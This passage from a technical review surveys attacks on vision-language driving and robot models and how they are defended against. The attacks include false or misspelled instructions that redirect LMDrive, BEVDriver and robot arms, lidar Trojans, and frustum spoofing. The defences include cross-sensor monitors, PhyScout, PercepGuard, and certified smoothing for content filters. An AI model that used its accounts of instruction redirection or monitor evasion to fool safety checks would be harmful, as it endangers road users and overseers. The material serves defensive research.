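Missing words were more dangerous. The collision rate was 4.5 times as high as normal, even though every output was a valid trajectory that would have passed a format check. The extra sensors did seem to help here, because the camera-only model had larger errors and more collisions.

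The study's summary score, which multiplies the relative collision rate by one plus the share of invalid outputs, obscures this difference. The malicious sentence scores 100.95%, which looks like almost no damage even though the model failed on half the frames. The calculation leaves out any collisions that the invalid frames might have caused.

Liao and colleagues also adapted the model during testing. They compared its trajectories from lidar alone, camera alone and all sensors together, and trained it further on whichever trajectory it assigned the highest probability. Invalid outputs fell from 2,916 to 32. However, the adaptation used 32 samples from the test data, so it is unclear whether it would work against a sentence new to the model.

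### False directions in a driving simulator

A fluent false instruction is a more realistic attack than a nonsensical one. Hamid, Cui and Liang (*ICR-Drive*, 2026) gave such instructions to two models that combine camera, lidar and language inputs, LMDrive and its successor BEVDriver. Both drove the same routes in the CARLA simulator, with the same weather and traffic, so that only the instructions changed. A misleading version might tell the car to ignore the navigation and turn right instead of left.

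| Model | Routes | Route completed, original | Route completed, misleading | Infraction score, original | Infraction score, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | short | 74.92% | 45.50% | 0.935 | 0.855 |
| BEVDriver | short | 81.30% | 43.32% | 0.874 | 0.861 |
| LMDrive | full | 44.25% | 40.04% | 0.821 | 0.806 |
| BEVDriver | full | 59.70% | 40.23% | 0.820 | 0.897 |

A higher infraction score means fewer collisions and traffic violations. On the short routes, both models completed far less of the intended route, but their infraction scores fell by much less. The most likely explanation is that the cars often followed the false direction and drove fairly normally along the wrong route. Lidar cannot prevent this if the road to the right is clear.

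The results on full routes are harder to interpret. Typing errors raised LMDrive's completion from 44% to 60%. Misspellings are unlikely to improve driving in themselves, so the increase suggests that small changes in wording can greatly alter how the model drives, for better or worse. LMDrive's four-point loss from misleading instructions on these routes is therefore weak evidence that such instructions harm its driving.

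LMDrive has also been attacked with altered camera images, which lowered its infraction score by 23.88% in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024). In one simulated drive, the car veered into a petrol station. None of these tests altered images, lidar data and instructions at the same time. Liao and colleagues degraded camera and lidar data together, but they did so to imitate bad weather, and they altered the prompts in separate runs.

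### Robot arms that perform a different task

Researchers have tested combined attacks more thoroughly on robot arms. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of attacks called VLA-Fool and tested them on OpenVLA, a model that moves an arm according to a camera image and an instruction. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

VLA-Fool alters the text, the image or the match between them. For the last of these, it changes image and text together to maximise

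L = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, w′ⱼ) |

where pᵢ is the model's vector for one of N image patches, wⱼ its vector for one of M words, and p′ᵢ and w′ⱼ are the vectors after the attack. If the patch showing a bowl and the word "bowl" had a similarity of 0.8 and the attack reduces it to 0.2, that pair contributes 0.6. The model then has difficulty finding the object that the instruction names.

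Attacks on this match caused 96% to 100% of tasks to fail on average. Appending random code to the instruction caused 82% to fail, and an optimised patch on the robot's arm caused all of them to fail. Because the patch alone was enough to make every task fail, these figures do not show that disrupting the match causes more failures than disrupting the image.

A failure here is any unfinished task, including one in which the arm grasps at empty air. In a separate study on the same benchmark, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without an attack. This makes VLA-Fool's weaker results, such as a 41% failure rate when a misleading sentence comes before the instruction, much less striking.

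That separate study, *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), used a far stricter definition of success. An attack counted as successful only if the robot failed its assigned task and completed one the attacker had chosen, while the instruction still appeared to request the original task. In the study's main example, a slight misspelling of "stove" made the robot put a bowl on a plate.

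To find such misspellings, the attacker first records what the model does when told outright to use the plate. The search then favours altered instructions with a low value of

max(0, d_target − d_original + μ)

where d_target and d_original are the distances between the robot's actions under the altered instruction and its actions under the two correctly spelled ones. The margin μ requires the actions to be clearly closer to the attacker's task. The attacker lets the robot act on promising candidates and adds the new camera views to the search, because an early movement changes everything the robot sees afterwards.

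The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases across nine robot models, changing 3.4 characters on average. These rates include only scenes in which the model could already perform both tasks. The attacker also needs to query the same model in the same scene, which would be hard to arrange for a moving car. The attack also worked on a real robot arm.

They also traced its cause inside one model. When they replaced the internal values for the misspelled destination with those for the correct word, the robot's first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. The instruction therefore controls these robots much more directly than written reasoning appears to control Alpamayo. *ReasonBreak*'s typing errors pushed a car off its path in no particular direction, and nobody has yet shown that a misspelling can send a road vehicle to a destination the attacker chose.

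### Why false instructions are hard to filter

Data from another sensor can contradict a false lidar point because both sensors measure the vehicle's surroundings. An instruction can't be checked in the same way because it expresses what someone wants. Cameras and lidar can show that a left turn would be dangerous, but not whether the passenger asked for it. The same words may be a legitimate request from a passenger or an attack from a compromised app.

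When Liao and colleagues added drivers' commands to the prompt, some of them illegal, RoboDriveVLM's path hardly changed on average. Ignoring instructions would be safe if the command was to run a red light, but it could be dangerous if a passenger smelled smoke and told the car to stop, even if every sensor showed a clear road.

LMDrive's dataset includes instructions that are unsafe or break traffic rules, so that a model can learn to reject them. This training helps with commands that conflict with the visible scene, but not with a false instruction to take a clear and legal road.

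Correcting the text has a similar limit because it doesn't check who sent the instruction. In one of Puthumanaillam and colleagues' tests, spelling correction reduced the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest task on a fixed list reduced it to 7.4%. The list is short because the robot has few tasks. *ReasonBreak*'s input cleaning also repairs damaged wording without checking the sender. A correctly spelled "turn right" from an attacker would pass through either filter unchanged.

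## Fusion that compares separate camera and lidar tracks

A camera and a lidar can both measure the distance to the same car, so a system can check one measurement against the other, whereas no sensor can confirm that a passenger asked for a right turn. If the lidar data put a car at 30 m and the camera image suggests 20 m, at least one of them is wrong. Ordinary fusion often misses the contradiction because it takes distance from the lidar or merges the two streams before comparing them.

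In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed two defences that make the comparison explicit. One directly targets the frustum attack. Hallyburton was also first author of the study that introduced that attack.

### Malicious code inside the lidar

The attack in this study uses a Trojan, which is malicious code or altered hardware that stays inactive in a sensor until triggered. It might arrive through a supplier or a software update. Signed timestamps would not stop it, because the lidar itself would sign the false data.

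The Trojan has much less information than a white-box attacker. It has access to the lidar's data packets and the contents of the sensor's data sheet, but not to the lidar's height or to information about the vehicle's other sensors or software. The packet format fixes the direction of every beam, so the Trojan can change only distances. That hardly restricts a frustum attack, which moves points along the line of sight.

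The vehicle's computer can check whether packets arrive on time and contain a plausible number of points, and the Trojan stays within those limits. To choose a target, it runs its own small lidar detector. This detector had a true positive rate of 57%, but the Trojan picked a real object 95% of the time by tracking objects over several frames and waiting for a good candidate. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that malware inside a lidar may lack the hardware to run such a network.

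The five attacks tested used the Trojan to add a false object, erase a real one, shift a real one along its line of sight, replay old scans forwards, or replay them backwards. Reverse replay can be hard to notice on a fairly straight road because an object's path covers much the same pixels in both directions. The old lidar boxes therefore still overlap with the current camera boxes.

Two of these attacks succeeded against Apollo 7.0's camera-lidar fusion in the CARLA simulator. A false object made the vehicle brake hard, and a reverse replay made it hit a stopped car.

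Hallyburton and colleagues focused on lidar because ordinary fusion depends heavily on it. In EagerMOT, a tracker that combines detections from both sensors, random errors of 100 pixels in the camera boxes barely affected tracking, while errors of 0.5 m in the lidar boxes degraded it considerably. They concluded that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety. Random errors are weak evidence for this, because Cheng and colleagues hid cars by attacking only the camera with optimised patches.

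### A separate score for each sensor

The first defence is a monitor that looks for objects which one sensor detects and the other should also detect but doesn't. It builds on the score that trackers commonly use to decide whether an object is real:

L = log(P_T / P_F)

P_T is the probability that the track belongs to a real object, and P_F is the probability that it is a false alarm. A matching detection raises the score, and a missing one changes it by log(1 − P_D), which is always negative. P_D is the probability that the sensor would have detected a real object at the track's position.

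With a single combined score, one sensor's detections can outweigh the other's missed detections. Suppose each lidar detection of a false car adds 3 to the score, and the camera should detect a real car 90% of the time. Each missing camera detection then adds log(0.1), or −2.3, so the score still rises by 0.7 per frame. If the score starts at zero, it reaches 7 after ten frames, and the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability that the car is real.

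The monitor keeps the two scores apart and accepts a confirmed track only if

|L_lidar − L_camera| < τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. In the example, the lidar score is 30 after ten frames and the camera score −23. The gap of 53 is clear evidence of a problem, even though the combined score looks convincing.

The monitor needs a realistic P_D. If the camera detects only 30% of unlit cars at night, the penalty for a missing detection should be 0.36 instead of 2.3. If the monitor kept using the daytime value, it would soon flag real cars that only the lidar can detect.

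A frustum attack can get around the monitor, because the camera keeps detecting the real car and both scores rise together.

### Comparing distances before merging tracks

The second defence therefore gives the camera its own distance estimate. A neural network called PGD draws 3D boxes from a single image. It infers distance from context, such as an object's apparent size and its position on the road.

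Each sensor's detections go to a separate Kalman filter, which tracks position, speed and size in three dimensions. Only then does the software match camera tracks with lidar tracks and merge the pairs. Hallyburton and colleagues call this track-to-track fusion. It merges pairs by covariance intersection, which in its standard form combines the two error estimates as

P⁻¹ = ω · P_L⁻¹ + (1 − ω) · P_C⁻¹

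P_L and P_C are the error covariances of the lidar and camera tracks (their variances, if only distance matters), and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The method avoids underestimating the merged track's error when the two tracks share an unknown error, for example from the same faulty estimate of the vehicle's own motion. It does not give the camera more influence, so the merged distance would normally still be almost exactly the lidar's. The protection comes from the matching step, which should keep tracks that disagree from merging.

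A constructed example shows what such a test can do. A real car is 20 m ahead, and the lidar data show a car at 30 m on the same line of sight. The camera network estimates 20 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is

z = |d_L − d_C| / √(σ_L² + σ_C²) = 10 / √(0.1² + 2²) = 5.0

where d is each sensor's distance and σ its standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two correct tracks would differ this much less than once in a million comparisons, so the software can safely treat them as different objects. Their boxes may still overlap in the image, but that is no longer enough for a match.

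A less accurate camera estimate weakens the test. With a standard deviation of 4 m, the same false car is only 2.5 deviations away and would pass a limit of three. The test would accept a false car up to 12 m behind the real one, compared with 6 m when the standard deviation is 2 m. Distance estimates from a single image usually get worse farther away. If the standard deviation is 10% of the distance, the test tolerates a shift of 15 m for a car 50 m away.

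Even a 6 m shift can be dangerous. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that plans to stop 26 m ahead will hit the real car at 4.8 m/s unless a later comparison reveals the error. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would reduce the permitted shift to 4 m, but would also reject 4.6% of correct matches. At ten comparisons per second, this would cause a false alarm about every two seconds for each tracked car.

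### Ten frames are not ten independent measurements

Averaging over frames would help compensate for an inaccurate camera if the errors in each frame were independent. Over ten frames, a standard deviation of 4 m would then shrink to 4/√10, or 1.3 m, and the false car at 30 m would be almost eight standard deviations away.

But most errors in a single-camera estimate persist from frame to frame. If the network takes an unusually large car for one of normal size, it will place it too close in every frame. When any two frames' errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n frames is

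σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.8, ten frames reduce the standard deviation only from 4 to 3.6 m, and more frames would barely reduce it further. The false car is then 2.8 standard deviations away and still passes.

A basic Kalman filter assumes independent errors, so its estimated uncertainty shrinks too quickly. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.3 m but the camera consistently underestimates distance by 4 m. A real car then appears to be about three standard deviations from its lidar track, which may raise a false alarm.

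The monitor's scores have the same weakness, because adding them frame by frame treats each detection as independent evidence. If deep shadow makes a camera miss a car for ten frames, the monitor counts that one failure ten times.

### Attack success before and after

Hallyburton and colleagues ran the attacks on 36 KITTI scenes and 135 nuScenes scenes, with PointPillars as the lidar detector in all four designs. An attack succeeded in a scene if it made the vehicle consider more frames unsafe than it did without the attack. The vehicle judged frames by responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for safe distances. Each cell gives the success rate on KITTI, then on nuScenes.

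| Attack on the lidar | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Forward replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Frustum attack | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

Ordinary fusion already blocks many attacks that put a false object where the camera detects nothing. It does little against the frustum attack, and on KITTI, replays succeeded more often against fusion than against lidar alone. This broadly fits the 2025 review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, which draws on 121 papers. In it, Zhang, Luo and colleagues assume that a sensor error spreads only if it dominates the fusion. They applied this rule by judgement when tracing each attack, so it gives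 a reason to expect many single-sensor attacks to fail but does not measure how many do.

The comparison probably makes ordinary fusion look somewhat worse than it is. Hallyburton and colleagues note that they had not tuned it and that it tracked many false objects even without an attack.

Track-to-track fusion was clearly the strongest design by this measure. The paper's introduction claims that false-object attacks succeed less than 20% of the time against the monitor, and that all attacks succeed less than 5% of the time against track-to-track fusion, but the detailed results are less favourable. The 14% success rate for reverse replay on KITTI corresponds to only five scenes, so the exact rate is uncertain.

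### Real objects that the defences delete

The success rate counts only cases where the vehicle detects a danger that does not exist. It omits the more serious error of losing track of a real obstacle. The next table shows how many more real objects per frame each design missed on KITTI because of the attack.

| Attack on the lidar | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
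|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removal | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Reverse replay | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Frustum attack | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

When the Trojan erased an object's lidar points, ordinary fusion usually kept tracking the object through the camera. Both secure designs missed about seven times as many objects as ordinary fusion, and nearly as many as lidar alone. When only one sensor detects an object, neither design can distinguish a false detection by that sensor from a missed detection by the other. Both designs treat the object as false and delete its track.

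In the earlier example of the car at 20 m, track-to-track fusion removes the lidar's car at 30 m because it has no matching camera track. It also removes the camera's car at 20 m because it has no matching lidar track, so the planner receives an empty lane. A 0% success rate for the frustum attack therefore means that the vehicle did not react to imaginary dangers, not that it would have avoided the real car.

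Even without an attack, track-to-track fusion missed somewhat more real objects than the other designs, which Hallyburton and colleagues call a remaining concern. They describe its false detections as on par with the others. They report no separate false alarm rate for the monitor and no running times. Track-to-track fusion must require some additional computing, because it needs a 3D camera detector and a second tracker.

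This approach may work worst for small objects. According to *ADoPT* (2023), a defence against lidar spoofing that works on raw points, converting sensor data into detections first can lose pedestrians and cyclists. If the camera network misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, the disagreement looks the same as an attack.

### PhyScout checks distance through movement in the image

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check the rest of the system's output, without a neural network for distance. It finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners and edges, and calculates their 3D positions from how they shift as the vehicle moves. It then predicts where the points should appear in the next image. When the perception software reports a new obstacle, PhyScout assigns the reported distance to the image points inside the obstacle's box. If that distance is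 false, the predicted and actual positions no longer match.

To detect hidden obstacles, PhyScout predicts where a recently detected car should now be and looks for its points there. If the points still match but the detector reports nothing, PhyScout raises an alarm. This lets it distinguish a false object from a missing one, which Hallyburton and colleagues' designs cannot do.

In the frustum example, however, the signal is small at first. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 1 m to the side of the stopped car's centre appears 50 pixels from the image centre. After the vehicle has moved 1 m, the point should be at 52.6 pixels if the car was 20 m away and at 51.7 if it was 30 m away, a difference of less than one pixel. After 5 m, the difference is 6.7 pixels. If both vehicles drive at the same speed, the point does not move in the image and provides no information about distance.

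Xu and colleagues tested an easier case, a false obstacle inserted on an empty road in CARLA. The points in its box came from distant kerbs. They also tested a hidden car, a car misclassified as a bird and two kinds of false vehicle position. PhyScout detected all these attacks, but the researchers had chosen its thresholds to cover the attacks in their experiments, so this is not an independent test. They altered messages inside Apollo instead of attacking the sensors.

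PhyScout's detection took 55 to 75 milliseconds, used about 8% of a desktop processor and needed no graphics card. In Apollo, false data took 208 milliseconds to produce a control command, so PhyScout could warn the controller before the vehicle acted.

Xu and colleagues tested the method's resistance to attackers who know about it by moving image points in one KITTI frame. They had to move more than 62% of the points to disturb the result. Optimised patches also had little effect. But both tests tried to increase the error and cause a false alarm, whereas an attacker hiding a false object would want to reduce the error.

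In a small physical test, an indoor vehicle drove at 1 m/s towards ordinary and altered stop signs. PhyScout detected every altered sign without a false alarm. The vehicle carried a camera and a motion sensor but no lidar, so PhyScout was not tested on checking a distance reported by lidar. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the camera creates a single point of failure, and exclude very dim light and heavy fog.

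### PercepGuard checks whether an object moves like its class

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different error with PercepGuard, a system that looks for objects the camera detector has misclassified. For instance, a screen on the back of a car might make the detector classify the car as a person, but the box around the car will usually still be wide and move like a car's.

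PercepGuard uses a small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. The network predicts an object's class using only the position, width and height of its bounding box in successive frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's class.

The network raised false alarms on 5% of unaltered objects in BDD100K, a dataset of real driving videos, and 8% in CARLA. At the 5% rate, a street with 20 objects would produce one false alarm on average. The network needed about five frames per object, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. The videos they used have only five frames per second, so the network observed each object for about a second.

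PercepGuard detected nearly all patches that were not designed to evade it. When the attacker also optimised the largest patch to change the shape of the bounding box, detection fell to 86% on BDD100K. Detection was 99% in CARLA when PercepGuard also used the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed, which can help because a person would not keep pace with a fast car. Since the two figures come from different datasets, they don't show how much the speed data improved detection. In physical tests with screens and projectors, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

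The two systems complement each other. PhyScout can check whether an object exists and how far away it is, while PercepGuard assumes the object exists and checks its class. A false lidar car that moves like a car would not trigger an alarm from PercepGuard. PercepGuard also can't evaluate an object that the detector has lost, because there is no track to classify.

### What the vehicle should do when the sensors disagree

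When the camera and lidar tracks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the example, the lidar data show the car at 30 m and the camera image suggests 20 m. If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s relies on the lidar, it brakes too gently and reaches the real car at 5.8 m/s. If it deletes both tracks, it may not brake at all.

Keeping the nearer position is safer here. The vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops in time, and if the camera was wrong, it has only lost a few seconds. But an attacker can exploit this rule by placing a false car 10 m ahead. The vehicle would then have to brake hard, at 5 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision.

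A better response would be to brake moderately at first, keep track of both possible positions and seek further evidence. The vehicle should brake harder as the nearer position approaches its minimum stopping distance. Radar can provide a third distance measurement. Hallyburton and colleagues also suggest comparing an object's lidar points with the surrounding ones, and using statistical tests to recognise replays. They note that an attack that made the camera and lidar disagree about every object would be easy to identify. The vehicle could then ignore the lidar and pull over using its remaining sensors.

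Other vehicles are another possible source. Hallyburton's Duke dissertation *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025) describes a method that estimates how trustworthy each connected vehicle is and weights its reports accordingly. In simulated cities, this reduced the effect of false, missing and shifted objects. For a single vehicle, the dissertation proposes, through feasibility studies, adding logical rules about how objects in a scene relate so that software can flag implausible detections.

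Xu and colleagues propose having PhyScout make the controller ignore commands based on false data. This would prevent unnecessary braking for a phantom object, but a false alarm could cancel braking for a real pedestrian. An alarm that can release the brakes therefore has to be far more reliable than one that can only make the vehicle more cautious, and the few scenes tested so far do not establish this reliability.

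### Checks that compare sensors fail when both are wrong

All of these methods need at least one correct source. If an attacker also makes the camera estimate 30 m, the difference between the two tracks is zero and the false car passes the check. Moving the camera's estimate from 20 to only 24 m is also enough, because the remaining gap of 6 m is just within three deviations. An object that neither sensor detects, such as the altered traffic cone, produces no tracks to compare.

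PercepGuard's tests measured this weakness. The table shows the CARLA results for attacks that altered the camera image alone or together with other data. An attack counted as successful if the object received the false class and PercepGuard raised no alarm.

| Data under the attacker's control | Attacks detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
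| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Losing the speed sensor hurt much more than losing the lidar. Man and colleagues explain that the network can infer relative speed from changes in the size of the box, so the lidar adds little new information to the camera's. A third sensor therefore helps only as far as it adds evidence that the attacker cannot change through the other two.

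## Fusion with a mathematical guarantee against limited tampering

PhyScout and PercepGuard caught most of the attacks researchers tried on them, but a new attack may still get past such checks. Certified robustness is a proof that no tampering within a set limit, such as 100 altered pixels, can change the output, even if the attack is new and the attacker knows the whole model.

The output may still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that limited tampering can't change it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of cases in which the output is correct and provably can't change. Without a certificate, an attack that changes the output may or may not exist.

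### A vote among random samples

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a certified defence that works with almost any fusion model. It runs the model on a small random sample of elements from each modality, where an element can be a pixel, a lidar point or a frame of video or sound. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common answer. If an attacker has altered only a few elements, most samples contain none of them, so the model gives the same answers on those samples as it would have without the attack.

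Suppose modality i has nᵢ elements, the attacker can modify rᵢ of them, and each sample contains kᵢ. The probability that a sample is clean in every modality is

ρ = Πᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. In the worst case, every sample with an altered element switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader then loses a share 1 − ρ of the votes and the runner-up gains as much, so the output is safe if

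p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

where p_A and p_B are the two answers' shares without the attack. Apart from tiny rounding terms, this is what the theorem of Wang and colleagues requires for modified elements.

If an attacker alters 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image and each sample contains 50 pixels, each sampled pixel has a 0.99 probability of being unaltered. The probability that all 50 are unaltered is therefore about 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. The theorem's exact formula, which assumes that no pixel is drawn twice in a sample, gives 0.604. Either way, the leading answer needs a lead of 0.79, which means winning almost 90% of the votes when there are only two possible answers.

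Now suppose the attacker also alters 60 of 10,000 lidar points, and each sample contains 50 points. The lidar part is clean with a probability of about 0.74, so the joint probability falls to 0.448. The required lead is then 1.10, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1, the whole vote. The lidar tampering alone would require a lead of only 0.52. A model could therefore have a certificate for each attack separately but none for the two together.

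Under the formula, a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half, so the average sample must contain fewer than about 0.7 altered elements. In the example, the camera contributes 0.5 and the lidar 0.3, and their total of 0.8 is slightly above that limit.

### Guarantees for emotions and road surfaces

MMCert was tested on two tasks, neither of which involved detecting cars or pedestrians. One used RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors speak with one of seven emotions. Each clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample contained 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips when up to eight video frames and up to eight audio frames were altered.

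Randomized ablation, the best earlier method of this kind for a single modality, guaranteed none. Wang and colleagues adapted it by pooling the video and audio frames and drawing 3,000 from the pool. Almost all the pooled frames are audio, so the sample contains only about four video frames but three times as many audio frames as MMCert's sample. The extra audio frames make it more likely that the sample includes an altered frame. MMCert avoids this problem by sampling video and audio separately.

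However, the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it used only 100 samples per clip. Even if all 100 agree, at the paper's confidence level this proves only that the leader would get at least 91.5% of the votes from all possible samples. With eight altered frames per modality, the pooled method needs a lead of about 0.92, which 100 samples can't establish, while MMCert needs 0.78. With ten altered frames, MMCert needs 0.93, and its certified accuracy fell to zero. More samples might have produced some certificates in both cases.

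Attackers who can only add or delete frames are easier to defend against. Certified accuracy was above 40% with ten added frames per modality and above 60% with ten deleted frames.

The other test is closer to driving and uses SNE-RoadSeg, a model that combines a camera image with a depth image from lidar to mark the pixels that show free road. Wang and colleagues trained it on 231 scenes from the KITTI Road dataset and tested it on 58. The method takes a separate vote on each pixel's label and gives no guarantee for pixels with an unclear result. The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying any pixel in an image. MMCert did better than randomized ablation for every tested combination of altered camera and depth pixels.

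### A limit much smaller than a printed patch

In the road test, each sample contained 9,000 of the 465,750 camera pixels and 1,000 of the 465,750 depth pixels. Even with unlimited samples and unanimous votes, the theorem allows a certificate against at most 31 altered pixels in each image, or 35 if the attacker alters only the camera image.

A printed patch half a metre square covers about 1,100 pixels from 15 m away if the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. To certify an output against that many altered pixels, MMCert could keep only about 290 camera pixels per sample, or 0.06% of the image, which is too little for most models to find the road.

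Part of the difficulty is that MMCert's guarantee covers altered pixels anywhere in the image, while a patch's pixels are all next to each other. Some certified defences are designed for patches, but those that Wang and colleagues cite, such as PatchCleanser, protect only one modality.

Even at the settings used, the model receives only 2% of the camera pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels. The originally trained model was inaccurate on such sparse inputs, so the researchers retrained it on images with at most 5% of their pixels. A road surface is large enough to recognise this way, but small objects would be harder. A pedestrian 20 m away fills roughly 85 by 25 pixels at the same focal length, and a sample would contain on average about 41 of those camera pixels and 5 depth pixels.

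A designer who expects more tampering with one sensor can take fewer elements from it. This improved the guarantees when the attacker could alter more depth pixels than camera pixels. But the designer has to predict which sensor is more exposed, and the model still needs enough data from that sensor to be accurate.

### Certifying a detector against a turned or shifted car

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-lidar detectors against rotation of the car ahead up to a certain angle, or changes in its distance within a certain range. Either change can alter thousands of pixels and most of the car's lidar points, far more than MMCert's limit allows, but a single number describes it.

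COMMIT adds random noise to the image and the point cloud, with a separate strength for each, runs the detector many times and takes the median output. A small change in the input can move this median only so far. To cover turns of up to 30 degrees either way, Huang and colleagues divided the range into steps of 0.1 degrees and ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each step. For all the angles in between, the median confidence can't fall below the lowest value found at percentile

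q = Φ( −√(M_C²/σ_C² + M_L²/σ_L²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_C and σ_L are the noise strengths for camera and lidar. M_C and M_L are the largest differences between the data at any angle and the data at the nearest tested angle. If M_C/σ_C is 0.6 and M_L/σ_L is 0.8, the square root is 1 and q is 0.16. The detector must then be confident enough in 84% of the noisy copies at every tested angle. The same method bounds how far each coordinate of the box can move, which gives a minimum overlap with the true box.

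The tests used 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. A certified detection has a confidence of at least 0.8, and a certified box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

| Model | Input | Certified detection, turns up to 30° | Certified box, turns up to 30° | Certified detection, 10–15 m away | Certified box, 10–15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
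| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | camera and lidar | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | camera and lidar | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's introduction highlights 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified boxes under rotation, but these figures come from different models. FocalsConv always detected the rotated car but had no certified boxes, while CLOCs had certified boxes in about half the scenes. Using two sensors helped, but the results depended heavily on how the model combined them.

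Adding noise can also make detection worse. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the ordinary CLOCs detected the car in every scene even at the worst angle, while the noisy version did so in only half. For turns of up to 30 degrees, the noisy version did better, detecting the car in 50% of scenes at the worst angle, compared with 3% for the ordinary one. A model can also perform much better than its certificates guarantee. With the car 10 to 12 m away, the noisy FocalsConv detected it in 97% of scenes at the worst distance tested, but only 5% of scenes had a certificate.

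The proof also assumes that, within each tiny step, the data at any two angles differ no more than the data at the step's two ends do. Huang and colleagues write that this is hard to prove, and they checked it on randomly chosen examples.

COMMIT offers almost no protection against a patch or spoofed lidar points. In its rotations and shifts, both sensors record the same real car in a new position. A frustum attack moves the lidar evidence but leaves the image unchanged, which no rotation or shift of a car would do. The noise gives very little protection against arbitrary changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white is a difference of √3, about seven times the noise strength in the rotation test. If the coordinates are in metres, moving one lidar point by 10 m is a difference of 40 times the noise strength. At either distance q is practically zero, and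 1,000 noisy copies can't establish anything useful.

### One limit for text and images

Later work has mostly moved from road scenes to language models. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for text and images generally can't be combined into one, much as the certificates for 100 pixels and 60 lidar points could not be combined. They derive a joint certificate for an attacker who adds a few tokens to the text and makes a limited change to the image.

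They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, using 400 memes whose picture and text seemed harmless separately but not together. The method certified 38% of the examples against up to three added tokens and a small image change, but hardly any against five or more tokens. An adaptation of MMCert certified none, because the model rarely recognised the harmful combination in random fragments.

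The certified image changes look fairly large, with an average radius of 3.76 when the attacker adds one token. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is still only about five pixels changed from black to white. It also depends on an unusually low threshold, because the filter labels an input unsafe if just 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. For images alone, the certified radius is

r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

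where p is the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe and τ is the threshold. If half the copies look unsafe and σ is 1, the radius is 3.9 with this threshold but zero with a majority vote. A content filter may be able to afford so much caution, but a car that braked whenever one in 22,000 noisy copies showed an obstacle would hardly move.

*SAGG* (2026) derives a certificate from the model's weights, without repeated sampling. If only one modality changes, the certified radius is the leading class's margin divided by 2L, where L is an upper limit on how much the class scores can change per unit of change in that modality. For example, a margin of 2 and an L of 4 give a radius of 0.25. The proof requires a separate encoder for each modality, followed by a linear classifier, so it does not apply to TransFusion, which uses lidar features to select image features through attention.

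Other work certifies parts of a model, such as the learned representations in multimodal language models (*Feature-Space Smoothing*, 2026). According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole process from fusion to following instructions remains difficult, and many attacks on a model's behaviour fall outside current guarantees. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), cites a finding that uncertified training against attacks on one channel can make a fusion model more vulnerable through another.

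### Running the model hundreds of times

The computation MMCert needs grows in proportion to the number of samples. With 100 samples per frame and ten frames per second, a vehicle would have to run its perception model 1,000 times per second. The joint certificate for text and images takes about 500 seconds per input on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. A faster version takes 44 seconds, but its guarantee covers only smaller changes.

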